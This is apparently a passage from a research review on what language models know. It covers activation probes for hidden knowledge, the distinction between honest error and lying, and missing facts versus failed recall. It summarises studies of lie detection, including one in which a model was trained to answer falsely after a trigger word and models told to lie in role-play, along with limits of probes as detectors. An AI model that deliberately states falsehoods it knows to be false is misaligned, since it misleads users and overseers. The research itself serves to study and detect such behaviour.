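A probe can look for the right answer in the activations even if the model never generates it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

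K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or from a probe trained to recognise correct answers. If the probe gives a higher K than every score based on the output does, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

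Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the output. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

The design addresses the common objection that a model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A probe that detects only uncertainty could reject wrong answers, but it would struggle to rank the right answer above every wrong one. However, the probe scores an answer after the model has read it, and the answer's words may activate information that the question alone does not. The result is strong evidence that these models can recognise facts they don't produce, but recognising a fact may be easier than producing it.

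Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. They blocked attention from the name in a question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the answer relied on an association with the name, as when a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors did not rely on such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when they did. A probe might therefore catch the guess about Valkenaar and miss the more convincing error about Obama.

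Probes also transfer poorly to new kinds of question. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly relied on quite different directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), instructing the model to judge whether a statement was true helped some probes trained on arithmetic work on factual questions, but not on harder tasks. A probe with only two labels also has to classify every statement as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label for statements the model has no information about, which a diagnosis of Valkenaar's birthplace would need.

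Even an accurate probe may detect a by-product of the computation that has no effect on the answer. Similarly, the over-compliance neurons predict false answers much better than they control them.

### Honest error and knowing falsehood

Neither a wrong answer nor evidence that the model knew the right one is enough to call a statement a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as stating something contrary to one's belief in order to make someone accept it. It treats the answer a model gives without pressure as its "belief", provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no workable definition where researchers can't tell what a model considers true.

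Tests of lie detectors often don't establish whether the model knew the right answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) objects that earlier benchmarks confuse missing knowledge with deception, and *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that models trained to lie for a test may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Telling FIBS* that the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so the text alone can't show whether it is a lie.

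*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared two small models. One had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones after a trigger word, and the other had learned only the wrong answers. When both made the same false statements, the first model's activations were spread over more directions, with a score 2.1 to 2.3 times as high. In larger models told to lie as part of a role-play, the score was also higher for lies than for honest answers.

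This comparison is sensible, but the evidence is thin. The score rises with prompt length, and Nyoma controlled for length in only one model, by padding the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:". This probably adds less variety to the activations than a real instruction. In the smallest Qwen model, ordinary hallucinations also had raised scores. Adding the "deception" direction to honest runs produced incoherent text, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the true answer in any of eight attempts.

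Behaviour alone can't distinguish the third case from the fourth. If a model answers "Deventer" to a plain question and "Utrecht" when the user insists on Utrecht, the user's claim may have displaced the right answer, or the model may still represent "Utrecht" as false while saying it. Without evidence from the model's activations from when it said "Utrecht", an investigator should report only that pressure changed the answer.

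### Missing facts or failed recall

Hidden knowledge and confident errors support the view that models encode more facts than their outputs show. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model, given the article's text up to that fact, could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact more than half the time. A fact counted as known if the model passed four questions without the article, two of them reversed. For example, one question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

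GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many facts from the least-read articles as from the most-read ones (94.5% against 99.5%), but it directly recalled far fewer from the least-read articles (63.3% against 84.6%). Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not stored.

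The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to show storage, but all four to show knowledge. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The effect is smaller in practice because results for the same fact are not independent, but a fair comparison would use the same rule for both. The preceding text may also contain clues that help a model guess. Reasoning helped much more with stored facts, which is better evidence of failed recall than the gap is.

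The opposing position is that most errors on rare, or "long-tail", facts come from missing knowledge. In Cheang and colleagues' test of LLaMA-3-8B, 94% of the answers about the least-read subjects were errors in which the model relied little on the subject's name, compared with 34% for the most-read. Small chat models also rarely gave the right answer when researchers asked them separately for the obscure facts the models had got wrong. But a model can also rely little on the name when it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, so the 94% includes an unknown number of recall failures.

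Much of the conflict comes from testing different models on different facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Failed recall is therefore a good first hypothesis when a leading model gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, but missing knowledge is a better one for a small model or a very obscure subject. For facts outside Wikipedia, nobody has shown which cause is more common in the leading models.

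Researchers could test whether a model knew the right answer by training two copies of an open model, the first on all its usual text and the second without the passages that state certain rare facts. Both copies would then complete those passages and answer plain questions about the facts, with the same number of attempts and the same pass mark. If the first copy completed 80% of the passages and the second completed 30%, about 50 percentage points of the first copy's score would come from learning the facts, and the rest from clues and guessing. If the first copy still answered most of the plain questions wrongly, the main problem would be failed recall. If both copies completed about equally few passages, the first copy would have barely learned the facts.
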